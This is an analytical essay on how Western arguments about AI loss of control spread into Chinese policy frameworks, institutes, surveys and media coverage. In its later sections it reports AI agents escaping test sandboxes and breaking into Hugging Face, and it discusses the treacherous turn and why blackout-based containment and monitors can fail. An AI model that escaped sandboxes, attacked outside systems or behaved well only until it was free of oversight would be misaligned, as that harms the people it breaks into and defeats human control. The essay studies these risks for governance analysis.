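Yao was even blunter at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, saying "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." His saying this at a major conference in China suggests that he did not sign the statements merely out of politeness to foreign colleagues. But some people signed more than one statement, so fewer people were behind them than the number of statements suggests. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang as a signatory of all three statements from the Oxford, Beijing and Venice meetings, and Xue signed two of them.

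### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at Bletchley. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how China came to have its own, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists, responding to comments from Tegmark, were enthusiastic about a possible Chinese institute. This is the most direct documented link between an author of the translated books and a Chinese institution, though there is no sign that Tegmark's book came up.

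A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation referred to risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". An official from Jiangsu Province went further in the People's Daily and called for research on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

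Several groups then competed to become the national institute. Local government departments set up AI safety bodies in Shanghai on 8 July and in Beijing on 3 September, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. At the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) finally launched in Paris in February 2025, alongside another intergovernmental summit. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI and research groups under the industry ministry, and its address is at Tsinghua. It mainly represents China abroad, and its website was in English only. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget. Britain's institute, by contrast, tests models and started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

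The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in part, proposes early-warning thresholds for AI systems with "catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version uses 生存性风险 for "existential risks", the same term as in the subtitle of Toby Ord's Chinese edition. But it mentions only early warning of such systems, not thresholds. The difference may just be loose translation, though a threshold would commit someone to act at a definite point. The word order in the organisation's name also differs, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

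Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who publicly championed CnAISDA, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues believe that the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions, while the experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophe. By September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* was predicting that a newer international organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

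### Loss of control enters an official text

TC260, a committee under the Cyberspace Administration, writes many of China's technical AI standards. It released its first framework on AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, on 9 September 2024. The official English text describes a risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans".

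The Chinese text is more guarded than the official English. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates the opening as "it is not ruled out that" AI could do these things, a hedge the English lacks. In the Chinese, AI also seeks to "compete" for control, which is milder than seizing it.

Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks in the framework. TC260 classed it as an ethical risk, along with discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. Its first remedy for ethical risks, filtering training data and verifying outputs, might reduce prejudice but would do little to stop an AI system from copying itself onto other computers.

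In a talk published as *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that a draft standard from May 2024 had not specified long-term risks. Chinese standards bodies may have been more willing to name these risks in a general framework than to require companies to test for them.

The revised framework of 15 September 2025 has a stronger version of the scenario, though the Chinese text still begins with "it is not ruled out". According to the text quoted by Tsinghua CISS, AI may first undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", which enable it to acquire resources, replicate itself and develop self-awareness. It might then seek power and compete with humanity for control. The leaps bring the scenario closer to the rapid self-improvement in *Superintelligence*, but the clause does not explain what would cause them.

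The drafters also added a principle of preventing "uncontrolled risks that could threaten the survival and development of humanity". Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that the revision had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. He included AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable behaviour by AI itself among these risks. Neither version is binding. TC260 issued a third in September 2026.

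Official bodies do not agree that the danger is urgent. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority", judging the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports this ranking and CAICT's observation that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks.

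### Where did the idea come from?

Singer and colleagues call the process diffusion. They argue that ideas about AI safety can spread to a different political system without a treaty and take a local form there, provided they fit the country's interests. Their best evidence is probably the pledge by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024, because it can be traced to a specific foreign model. At a summit in Seoul that May, leading developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu, had promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. A Chinese industry alliance later produced a domestic version of these commitments. Since the original commitments came from companies and governments at a summit, the pledge is evidence for the influence of summits more than of books.

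CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on governing AI risk, similarly acknowledges drawing widely on international initiatives, other economies' efforts and industry practice.

Officials could also have found much of the idea in Chinese sources. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on a set of principles that included controllable AI. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that called for AI to stay "always under human control". Xi Jinping used very similar words in Shanghai in July 2026 (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Both frameworks mention self-awareness. Bostrom's argument does not depend on it, but Zhao Tingyang and Huang Tiejun's group had both treated it as a source of danger. However, Huang's group had also drawn on *Superintelligence*, so drafters who relied only on Chinese research could still have taken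 ideas from Bostrom indirectly.

Security doctrine offers another explanation. Chinese leaders encourage "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which means preparing for the worst case and deciding in advance what must never happen. Weng Chunlu (2025) applies this approach to AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"). Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, compares an AI disaster to a "Chernobyl accident" and uses the comparison to argue for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. An official who thinks this way has reason to list loss of control as a risk, but must first have heard that a machine might seek power.

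The 2025 phrase about humanity's "survival and development" bears a misleading resemblance to the two halves of Bostrom's definition, extinction and the loss of humanity's potential. The Chinese government has long described survival and development as the most basic human rights, so a drafter could have used the pair without thinking of Bostrom.

Diplomacy explains CnAISDA better than it explains the frameworks. TC260 wrote the first framework in order to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023, and published both versions in Chinese and English. But officials released the 2025 version at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was a week away. TC260 had also started planning Chinese standards based on the first version within four months of its release. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for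 a domestic audience.

Even for CnAISDA, diplomacy is only part of the explanation. France and India had announced their own institutes the month before, and neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have joined the international conversation without raising that question either, so CnAISDA's focus on catastrophic risk probably stems partly from what Yao, Xue and their colleagues believed. Most likely, scientists in contact with foreign colleagues raised the concern, and the state had its own reasons to give them a platform. Geopolitechs is more sceptical of the scientists' influence in China and considers that much of the academic debate has had little effect on policy.

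The best evidence that a particular book or essay mattered would be a drafter's recollection, a reading list for officials or an early draft that cites it. Zheng Nanning would be a good person to ask. He was on the BAAI programme with Russell and Hinton in June 2023, and he briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. The official summary of that briefing warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In July 2025 he warned that people might lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It is not publicly known what he told the Politburo about this or what he had been reading.

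The influence is easier to trace in the work of Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In a late 2025 essay, he proposed that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies. He cited leading AI scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. This is still only an academic's proposal, but if China adopts such a power and its drafters cite his essay, that will link the law to those warnings.

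### A survey of elite students

There is little sign that public alarm pushed officials to act. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. They recruited students through each university's "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform open only to current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan.

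| Statement | Agreed | Neutral or unsure | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI will develop safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
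| AI may threaten the existence of the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |

Half of the students expected AI to surpass human intelligence, but only about one in six thought it might threaten humanity's existence. At least 65% of those who expected superhuman AI therefore did not agree that it posed such a threat. Many students accepted one of Hawthorne's two premises, that AI would become extremely powerful, but not the other, that it would destroy humanity.

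The students ranked surveillance as the most worrying risk from AI, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. On first choices alone, existential risk came second to surveillance, which suggests that a minority felt strongly about it. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when asked a nearly identical question, so the result does not show that Chinese students were unusually dismissive.

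Of the students surveyed, 60.7% did not expect AI to develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Advocates of international talks could cite this finding, but "safely" can mean many things. A student worried about an arms race could have given the same answer as one worried about extinction.

The respondents were volunteers from two elite universities, and about 60% were men, so the sample cannot represent the Chinese public. They answered before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and a single survey cannot show whether opinions were changing. None of the reported questions concerned what the students had read, so the results cannot show whether those who feared extinction got the idea from a book, a lecture or a film.

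## American essays in Chinese media, 2024 to 2026

Two articles survey Chinese media coverage of specific American essays on advanced AI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum in April 2025, reports that engagement was low and that some readers took the essay for science fiction. A year later Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, wrote in AI Frontiers of "serious, sympathetic engagement". According to both, Chinese outlets often left out the passages about China.

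### Four essays and how far they travelled

In "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues that the United States should keep its lead in AI through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027" (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a fictional race to superintelligence between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, describes the main dangers of what he calls "powerful AI" and how to defend against them. All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

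During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Duff analysed coverage of them in 61 mainland Chinese sources, including news articles, WeChat posts and Zhihu threads. He had learned to read Chinese professionally for a posting to Hong Kong.

| Essay | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | Sources mentioning US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 13 | hundreds of thousands | not given |
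| Superintelligence Strategy | 6 | hundreds of thousands | not given |
| AI 2027 | over 20 | over 1 million | 60% |
| The Adolescence of Technology | over 20 | over 1 million | 18% |

The readership figures are rough. If they come from adding up views, someone who read three articles about AI 2027 is counted three times, which makes the totals too high. WeChat hides exact counts above 100,000, which can make the totals too low, but only six of the 61 sources passed that number. A million views is a lot for a long essay about machine intelligence, though very few relative to China's population of 1.4 billion.

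"Situational Awareness" got a second wave of Chinese articles about a year after it came out, because Aschenbrenner had started a hedge fund and its returns made news. These articles had little to do with the dangers of AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" got the least attention. Duff suggests this was because its subject, nuclear-style deterrence between China and the United States, was more sensitive than the others and duller for people who follow technology.

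State bodies played little part in the coverage. The Paper carried pieces on AI 2027 and on Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". Most of the other coverage came from commercial technology and finance outlets, and the WeChat accounts AI Era and Synced produced the best summaries.

### AI 2027 in its first four days

AI Era published its article on AI 2027 on 4 April 2025, less than a day after the original appeared. The headline said that the doomsday timeline had arrived, that artificial superintelligence would take over the world in 2027, and that humans would become NPCs, the background characters in a video game. The Paper and Sina Finance, a large financial site, republished the article.

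The article begins with an eight-step timeline. AI automates programming in early 2026, learns to improve itself in June 2027 and overtakes human researchers in September. By December, a system called Agent-5 is consolidating its power and people have a few months left to control their future. China does not appear in the timeline. In the original, China "wakes up" to the importance of advanced AI in mid-2026 and concentrates its research around DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal an American model.

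AI Era's article closes with criticism from experts who thought the scenario unscientific or unrealistic, but also with Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Readers of The Paper could therefore learn that a former OpenAI researcher expected machines to take over and roughly when he expected it to happen.

In AI 2027, people see warning signs that the AI is not pursuing the goals they gave it, but they carry on because each country is afraid of the other. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee slows down, gets its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. A reader of a version without DeepCent, the story's Chinese AI company, would have had trouble seeing why nobody stops the American company. It would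 seem reckless for no reason, and the obvious remedy, an agreement between the two governments, would never come up.

Zhihu users discussed AI 2027 more fully. A question posted there on 4 April about its predictions drew at least 36 answers and 155,480 views. The most hostile contributors called it "semi-science fiction" and suspected that Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted to influence American policy. One contributor gave it some credit because Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had turned out well, but remained critical. On the EA Forum, by contrast, a user called Manuel had recommended it as the best-researched report on such a scenario that he knew of.

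Others on Zhihu argued about the substance. One accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about the difficulty of alignment, and warned against developing AGI in secret. Another thought political instability and ordinary human behaviour might disrupt the timetable. Contributors also debated American restrictions on chip sales to China.

Many readers objected to China's role in AI 2027. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China, claiming that 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants. A few replied that Beijing should take Taiwan. An English-speaking reader on LessWrong thought the theft of the American model was enough to make Chinese readers dismiss the report as more "China bad" noise, especially after DeepSeek had shown what Chinese companies could do without stealing anything. Readers could plausibly dismiss AI 2027 for this reason, whatever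 they thought about the dangers of superintelligence. This also suggests that AI Era's cuts may have made readers more willing to consider the rest of the argument.

On Bilibili, a user uploaded the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. The LessWrong researchers point out that the missing part includes the sections "Race with China" and "Misalignment", and think the uploader preferred to avoid questions of power and control. The clip is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it contains the first four sections in order, and the next section is about whether superintelligence could transform science, a topic that would not concern censors. The uploader may have got tired of subtitling. The researchers looked through the account for later instalments and found none.

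In a second Bilibili video, a user called 7okis walked viewers through the scenario and kept most of the early episodes involving China. From the ending in which humanity survives, 7okis cut the peaceful protests against the Chinese government in 2030. Evidently the video could cover rivalry with America but not a popular movement against the Party. It also left out the ending in which everybody dies, so viewers had to look that up themselves.

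The longest Chinese discussion of the race was on Liu Wei's personal blog. Liu called China 东大 ("Big East"), a euphemism any Chinese reader would recognize. He covered the theft, the failed attempt to catch up and the secret deal in which a Chinese AI betrays its makers. He described only the ending in which the race continues, which made the story more hopeless than Kokotajlo's original. Liu may not have been living in China, since he used WordPress, which is hard to run from there.

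The most faithful summary appeared on Juejin, a site for programmers, under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It covered the theft, Taiwan and both endings, and had 24 views two weeks later. The LessWrong researchers suspect the label gave its author cover to discuss sensitive subjects. If so, the label helped the author tell people about a scenario that writers on Zhihu dismissed as science fiction. Counting how often Chinese writers use the phrase would therefore be a poor measure of how many dismissed the warning.

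Liu Pangpang, a blogger on Tencent News, called AI 2027 scaremongering (唬人) but still worth reading. He kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and added, with a smiling emoji, that surely it had already woken up. On the microblogging site Weibo, an account affiliated with Peking University insisted that the scenario was not science fiction. It cited the race between the United States and China as a reason slowing down would be difficult, and called for a wider conversation about what kind of future people wanted.

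### Amodei's essay with some of it missing

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026. It was about 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), so most people would encounter it through a summary. In the United States, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei saw a "real danger" of civilization-level damage. AI Era published a summary in China the next day. It compared AI to a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", which is surprisingly warm given that he campaigns to keep advanced chips out of China.

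In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the American blogger thezvi thought Amodei was writing for people who knew the basics but had not considered them much. AI Era's readers probably fit that description. Amodei also made his warning easier to accept by distancing himself from "doomerism", the belief that disaster is inevitable, which he considers quasi-religious.

On 29 January the financial news site Wallstreetcn published a long news summary followed by what it called a full translation. The summary suits investors, covering Amodei's forecast of 10–20% annual economic growth and the possible loss of half of all entry-level office jobs before it covers biological weapons. It includes his call for strict controls on chip exports but does not name the country they are meant for.

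Duff noticed that the translation omitted the paragraph singling out the Communist Party, and thought the rest was intact. But an English rendering on the investment platform Longport, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), suggests that more is missing.

The missing paragraph came from a list in which Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, "in order of severity". The Party comes first. He writes that China's government is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state, and that the Chinese people themselves are most likely to suffer from its use of AI. The translation still presents the list as being in order of severity, but the first entry is now democracies that are competitive in AI. Anyone reading only the Chinese would conclude that Amodei fears the United States and its allies more than any dictatorship, which is close to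 the reverse of what he wrote.

In the translation, an earlier list of tools such an actor might use has three entries: autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic advice. Someone apparently removed an entry on surveillance, because the entry on strategic advice mentions three tools before it when there are only two, and a later passage discusses mass surveillance as though the list had included it. In the passage about chips, Amodei appears to attack the arguments for "this sale", although the text has not mentioned a sale or identified the buyer.

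Several passages that stayed in are at least as provocative as those removed. Amodei still writes that China is years behind the United States in mass-producing the best chips, and that there is no reason to give "their AI industry" a boost, so readers can easily infer that the buyer is China. He still names Taiwan, next to Ukraine, as a democracy to be defended. He still wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken authoritarian governments from within, and suggests that people may no longer be able to accept dictatorship once powerful AI exists. An editor looking for political trouble would surely have caught the mention of Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The gaps look more like the result of a quick search for the Party's name, by a person or perhaps by translation software.

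The translation was still useful on the question of catastrophic risk. Amodei asks readers to imagine a nation of 50 million geniuses, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027. His first worry is what this nation would want, and whether it could take over the world if it chose to. The translation includes that passage, as well as his worry that AI could help a disturbed individual make a biological weapon and his view that this is one of the few areas where countries might agree on restraint.

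Other Chinese versions made gentler changes. The technology account 硅星GenAI referred in its summary to "misuse for seizing power" without saying by whom. A headhunting company's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Another American proposal treated China as a partner and did not need softening. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and several Chinese sites ran a commentary on it that stressed the risk and Sanders's idea of a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War.

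### Why the two studies disagree

The LessWrong researchers wrote that engagement was low "across the board", but their view counts do not quite support this. The typical post about AI 2027 had almost no readers, but the Zhihu thread was popular, and dozens of people argued there. The researchers report counts for four of their nine items, about 156,000 views in all, and the thread accounts for more than 99% of them. They had no counts for the AI Era article on Sina Finance or The Paper.

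They concentrated on 4 to 7 April 2025 and acknowledged that more coverage followed. Duff, working about a year later, found more than 20 sources on AI 2027 alone. He put Zhihu discussion of the scenario at nearly 200,000 views, not much more than the single thread had already reached in April 2025. If both figures include that thread, most of the interest on Zhihu came within the first few weeks.

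The nine items were also not all independent reactions. Several give the length of AI 2027 as 76 pages instead of 71, so their writers probably copied from one another. One blog that repeated the mistake also left out China. Its author may have done so deliberately, or may have condensed AI Era's version without noticing the omission.

Duff's most quoted figure is that 85% of his sources, about 52 of the 61, were neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's claims. That is an odd basis for calling the engagement *sympathetic*. Translations and quick summaries are neutral almost by definition, and a journalist can accurately report that Amodei fears a takeover by machines while privately thinking it absurd. The other nine sources did express an opinion, but Duff doesn't say which way they leaned.

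His material contains some signs of real concern. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car, discussing where to eat while the front of the car is already over the cliff. But we can't tell from one striking comment how common the feeling was. Page views wouldn't show this either, since they would also count readers like the programmer Lao Mein's colleagues, who found AI safety interesting and then went back to work.

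Neutral coverage is much better evidence about politics. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and regards its ruling party as a danger to the world. If the authorities had wanted the press to attack American warnings as a plot to hold China back, his essay would have been an excellent target. Most outlets summarised it calmly, and Duff reasonably concludes that there was no coherent official line on such warnings in early 2026. Both studies predate Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development, so they cannot show whether coverage stayed calm afterwards.

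Duff goes further and suggests that this coverage makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced AI without knowing that they might lose control of it. He thinks people who write for AI Era or Synced may influence officials and company staff. He bases this on Matt Sheehan's work on Chinese regulation, which describes academics and journalists absorbing foreign debates and passing them on. The hypothesis is sensible, but Duff gives no example of an official or engineer who changed anything after reading one of these articles.

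The studies' findings on China are closer than their conclusions suggest. Five of the nine items from April 2025 mention the US–China race: the Zhihu thread, the video by 7okis, and the posts on Weibo, Juejin and Liu Wei's blog. That is 56%, close to the 60% that Duff found for AI 2027, though with so few items the match could be luck. Whether readers saw anything about China also depended heavily on the source, since the version in The Paper didn't mention it and the popular Zhihu thread had a lot about it.

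Neither sample is random, and both miss conversations in private WeChat groups. Duff's may also make the coverage look more cautious than it was, because he searched in 2026 for articles dating back to 2024 and would have missed any outspoken ones that platforms had deleted. The LessWrong researchers worked within weeks of publication, which is probably why they found the outspoken Juejin post with 24 views.

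### Were the omissions self-censorship?

Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned it. Both studies attribute the gaps mainly to choices that writers and editors made without orders from the state. The LessWrong researchers add that outsiders can't tell whether a cautious author, an editor, a publisher's guidelines or an official was responsible for AI Era's timeline.

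There is good evidence against a general ban. The AI 2027 website was open to readers in China without a VPN, the software people use to get around the country's blocking of foreign sites, even though the scenario includes a coup and a democratic revolution. Commenters on LessWrong suggested that censors might not have noticed the site, since China blocks sites by adding them to a list, which can take months. That was plausible in April 2025 but is less convincing now, because Duff reported in May 2026 that all four essays still appeared to be accessible. Another commenter suggested that the censors could tell a prediction from a call to action. Zhihu also let its users discuss the rivalry at length and listed the thread among its trending posts, so the subject itself was not forbidden.

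If officials did not order the cuts, editors may have made them for reasons other than fear. Reducing a 71-page scenario to eight lines means dropping nearly everything. Duff himself thinks audiences were more interested in the technology than in geopolitics. An editor might also remove an insult to China because readers would resent it, which is a commercial decision, or because the editor resents it too.

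The difference between 60% and 18% has more than one possible explanation. Rivalry with China drives the plot of AI 2027, so the story is hard to summarise without it, whereas Amodei deals with China mostly in one of his five sections. Even a writer with no political worries would therefore mention China less often when summarising his essay. Political caution could also explain the difference, because DeepCent is an invented company, while Amodei accuses the real Communist Party. The 18% is also only about four of the twenty-odd articles on Amodei.

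A comparison with other countries would help separate these explanations. One LessWrong commenter suggested running the same analysis on Western coverage of AI 2027, but nobody seems to have done so thoroughly. If half of American summaries of Amodei's essay also said nothing about China (an invented figure), Chinese politics, pride and editorial taste would have to explain only 32 percentage points of the 82% that Duff found.

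The translations are stronger evidence than the summaries, because a translator has no need to save space. Wallstreetcn printed thousands of words on taxes, farming and the labour market but dropped a paragraph on the Party. The headhunting company's case is clearer still, because it kept the accusation but replaced the Party's name with a longer phrase, "large state entities". Neither boredom with the subject nor a wish to shorten the text would explain that change. Liu Wei's "Big East" is a similar substitution. Both are difficult to explain except by caution about naming names, although the people involved may have been worried about an automatic filter delaying a post, not about punishment.

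The LessWrong researchers hoped to use censorship to gauge how seriously Beijing takes the race to AGI. If AGI became a national-security priority, they expected the authorities to block more foreign forecasts, tighten control of Chinese discussion and issue their own official message. But substitutions like these would look the same whether or not Beijing cared about AGI, because Chinese editors were avoiding criticism of the Party long before anyone wrote about superintelligence and would have handled an essay on an unrelated subject the same way.

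## Reasons given in 2026 for doubting the extinction argument

Most Chinese coverage of the American essays took no position on whether AI might destroy humanity. In 2026 the New York Times published two reports on why so few people in China seemed to fear that it would. The first, published in March and reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Where are China's AI doomers?*, looks for the causes of a general optimism about AI. The second deals directly with extinction and came out in late September, after several American researchers had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. It is cited here from a Russian summary by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, so the exact wording of its quotations is uncertain.

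### Optimism and silence

A 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries found that 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The Star attributes much of the gap to everyday experience. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots help patients avoid hospital queues, and most of the leading Chinese models are free. Some parents said they were comfortable with AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. The technology writer Afra Wang described her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has an online shopping addiction. Wang wrote that people with such memories see AI as the next step in progress that has never reversed.

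This explains optimism about AI, but it gives no reason to think extinction is impossible. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a small chance of disaster. A long run of progress is also weak evidence about a failure that could happen only once.

The public calm may also be partly artificial. Chinese officials promote AI as a source of economic growth, and The Star suggests that they may be silencing pessimists. After crashes involving self-driving cars drew wide attention online, censors removed posts about them. State media compared taxi drivers who feared for their jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. Trade unions have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West, but China bans independent unions.

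Silence is therefore weak evidence of disbelief. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 users are worried about AI and everyone writes one post. If censors or the users themselves remove two-thirds of the worried posts, 100 remain beside 700 calm ones. A visitor would conclude that one user in eight is worried, when the true figure is three in ten.

It is less clear how far this applies to extinction, because the known deletions concern car crashes, and Zhihu let its users argue about AI 2027 for days. A better example of caution is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which went viral in September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a translation. Liu described two possible futures. In the hopeful one, which he called communism, living standards rise greatly, but he broke off after a sentence because he was afraid the passage would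 not get past the censors. He finished describing the other, in which a few companies own everything. Censorship evidently makes people careful about the politics of AI, whatever their political views.

Official statements about the public mood are also weak evidence. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* replied to an American opinion article that had predicted a Chinese panic. The reply called public discussion in China "notably more clear-eyed" and ruled out any "freak out", but a state newspaper would probably have printed the same thing if people had been frightened.

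### "A very early stage"

Jie Cai, who studies AI safety and human-computer interaction at Tsinghua, said the Chinese industry often ignores discussions of AI ending the world. According to Minval, Cai said people in the industry still see AI as at a very early stage, so they focus on capabilities and innovation. Cai was describing other people's priorities and may not share them.

There is a good case for those priorities. Aircraft safety rules written before anyone had flown would have guarded against the wrong accidents, and rules for superintelligence written now could go wrong in the same way. Most Chinese companies are also building products far more modest than superintelligence. Xi Jinping has told the industry to "prioritise practical application", and a programmer adding an assistant to a map app has little reason to think about human extinction.

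But the argument is about timing, and a distant danger can still need early work. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous systems are fifteen years away and reliable methods of control would take twelve years to develop. Work would then have to begin within three years. Cai's colleagues would need to show that control can be achieved quickly, or that there will be clear warning before it is needed.

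Some people in the industry don't consider AI immature. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run fast on chips, and expects AI to match or surpass him at this within six months to a year. He carries on because other companies would end his career anyway if he stopped. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, is more worried than Liu about safety. In an interview carried by 中华网's *专家称AI安全投入远远不够 需更多资源保障模型安全* ("Expert says spending on AI safety is far too low", 2026), he found it alarming that a general model with no special training could outdo most professionals at olympiad mathematics. He wanted more effort spent on testing models' reliability and safety than on extending their abilities.

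Government policy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has barely begun. The AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Any flaw engineers discover after that will already be in hospitals, offices and phones.

### Could the state just cut the power?

Minval also reports a political argument from an unnamed woman. She said the authorities can black out an entire city at once and take away people's phones, and she asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer is a threat to it. She seems to have been describing an obstacle to persuasion, perhaps one she had met herself.

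The argument that a state could stop an escaped AI agent is strong. An AI system needs electricity, chips and network connections, and all of these are on some government's territory. The Chinese government has more practice than most at cutting people off from a network. It can also act before a product is released. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules. Minval's summary suggests that if an AI agent escaped, the state could disconnect the internet, impose a blackout and punish whoever was responsible.

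A blackout stops a program only where it is running, though. Software is easy to copy, and the regulator's own framework treats self-replication as a possibility. Cutting power to a Chinese city would not stop a copy in Singapore or Virginia, and to shut that copy down Beijing would need help from a government it might not trust. Chinese companies have already put many models beyond Beijing's control by publishing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, according to The Straits Times. Officials in Beijing could not have switched off that copy. The break-in shows that agents can attack computers outside their developer's control, but not that they can spread and survive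 there.

A blackout also does more harm as people come to depend on AI. If AI+ meets its target, cutting off the system would mean cutting off hospitals and deliveries too. If monitors raise twenty alarms a year and only one is genuine, an official who blacks out a city every time will do it needlessly nineteen times, and will learn to wait. A machine that behaved well until it was safe from interference, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, might not set off an alarm at all.

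Sceptics in the West would agree with the unnamed woman about today's systems. Amodei has warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet. Gary Marcus, an American critic of the AI industry, called it absurd to think that the entire internet is so vulnerable, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？* ("AI could kill all humans, and the US–China race can't stop?"), a Taiwanese summary of Guardian reporting. The same article cites a British government assessment that Anthropic's model Mythos could break into only small, poorly defended systems without help. Such findings concern particular models and go out of date quickly, but they suggest that a government could still contain a rogue program in 2026.

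Chinese regulators seem to want more protection than the ability to switch an AI off. In May 2026 three government bodies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also got around a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute.

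The belief that the state can handle anything may have survived partly because of the word "controllable". Chinese leaders have long asked for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the context suggested that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. A government can have sovereign control over AI, for example by owning the data centres, without knowing how to make the software do what it wants.

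### A Western monster story?

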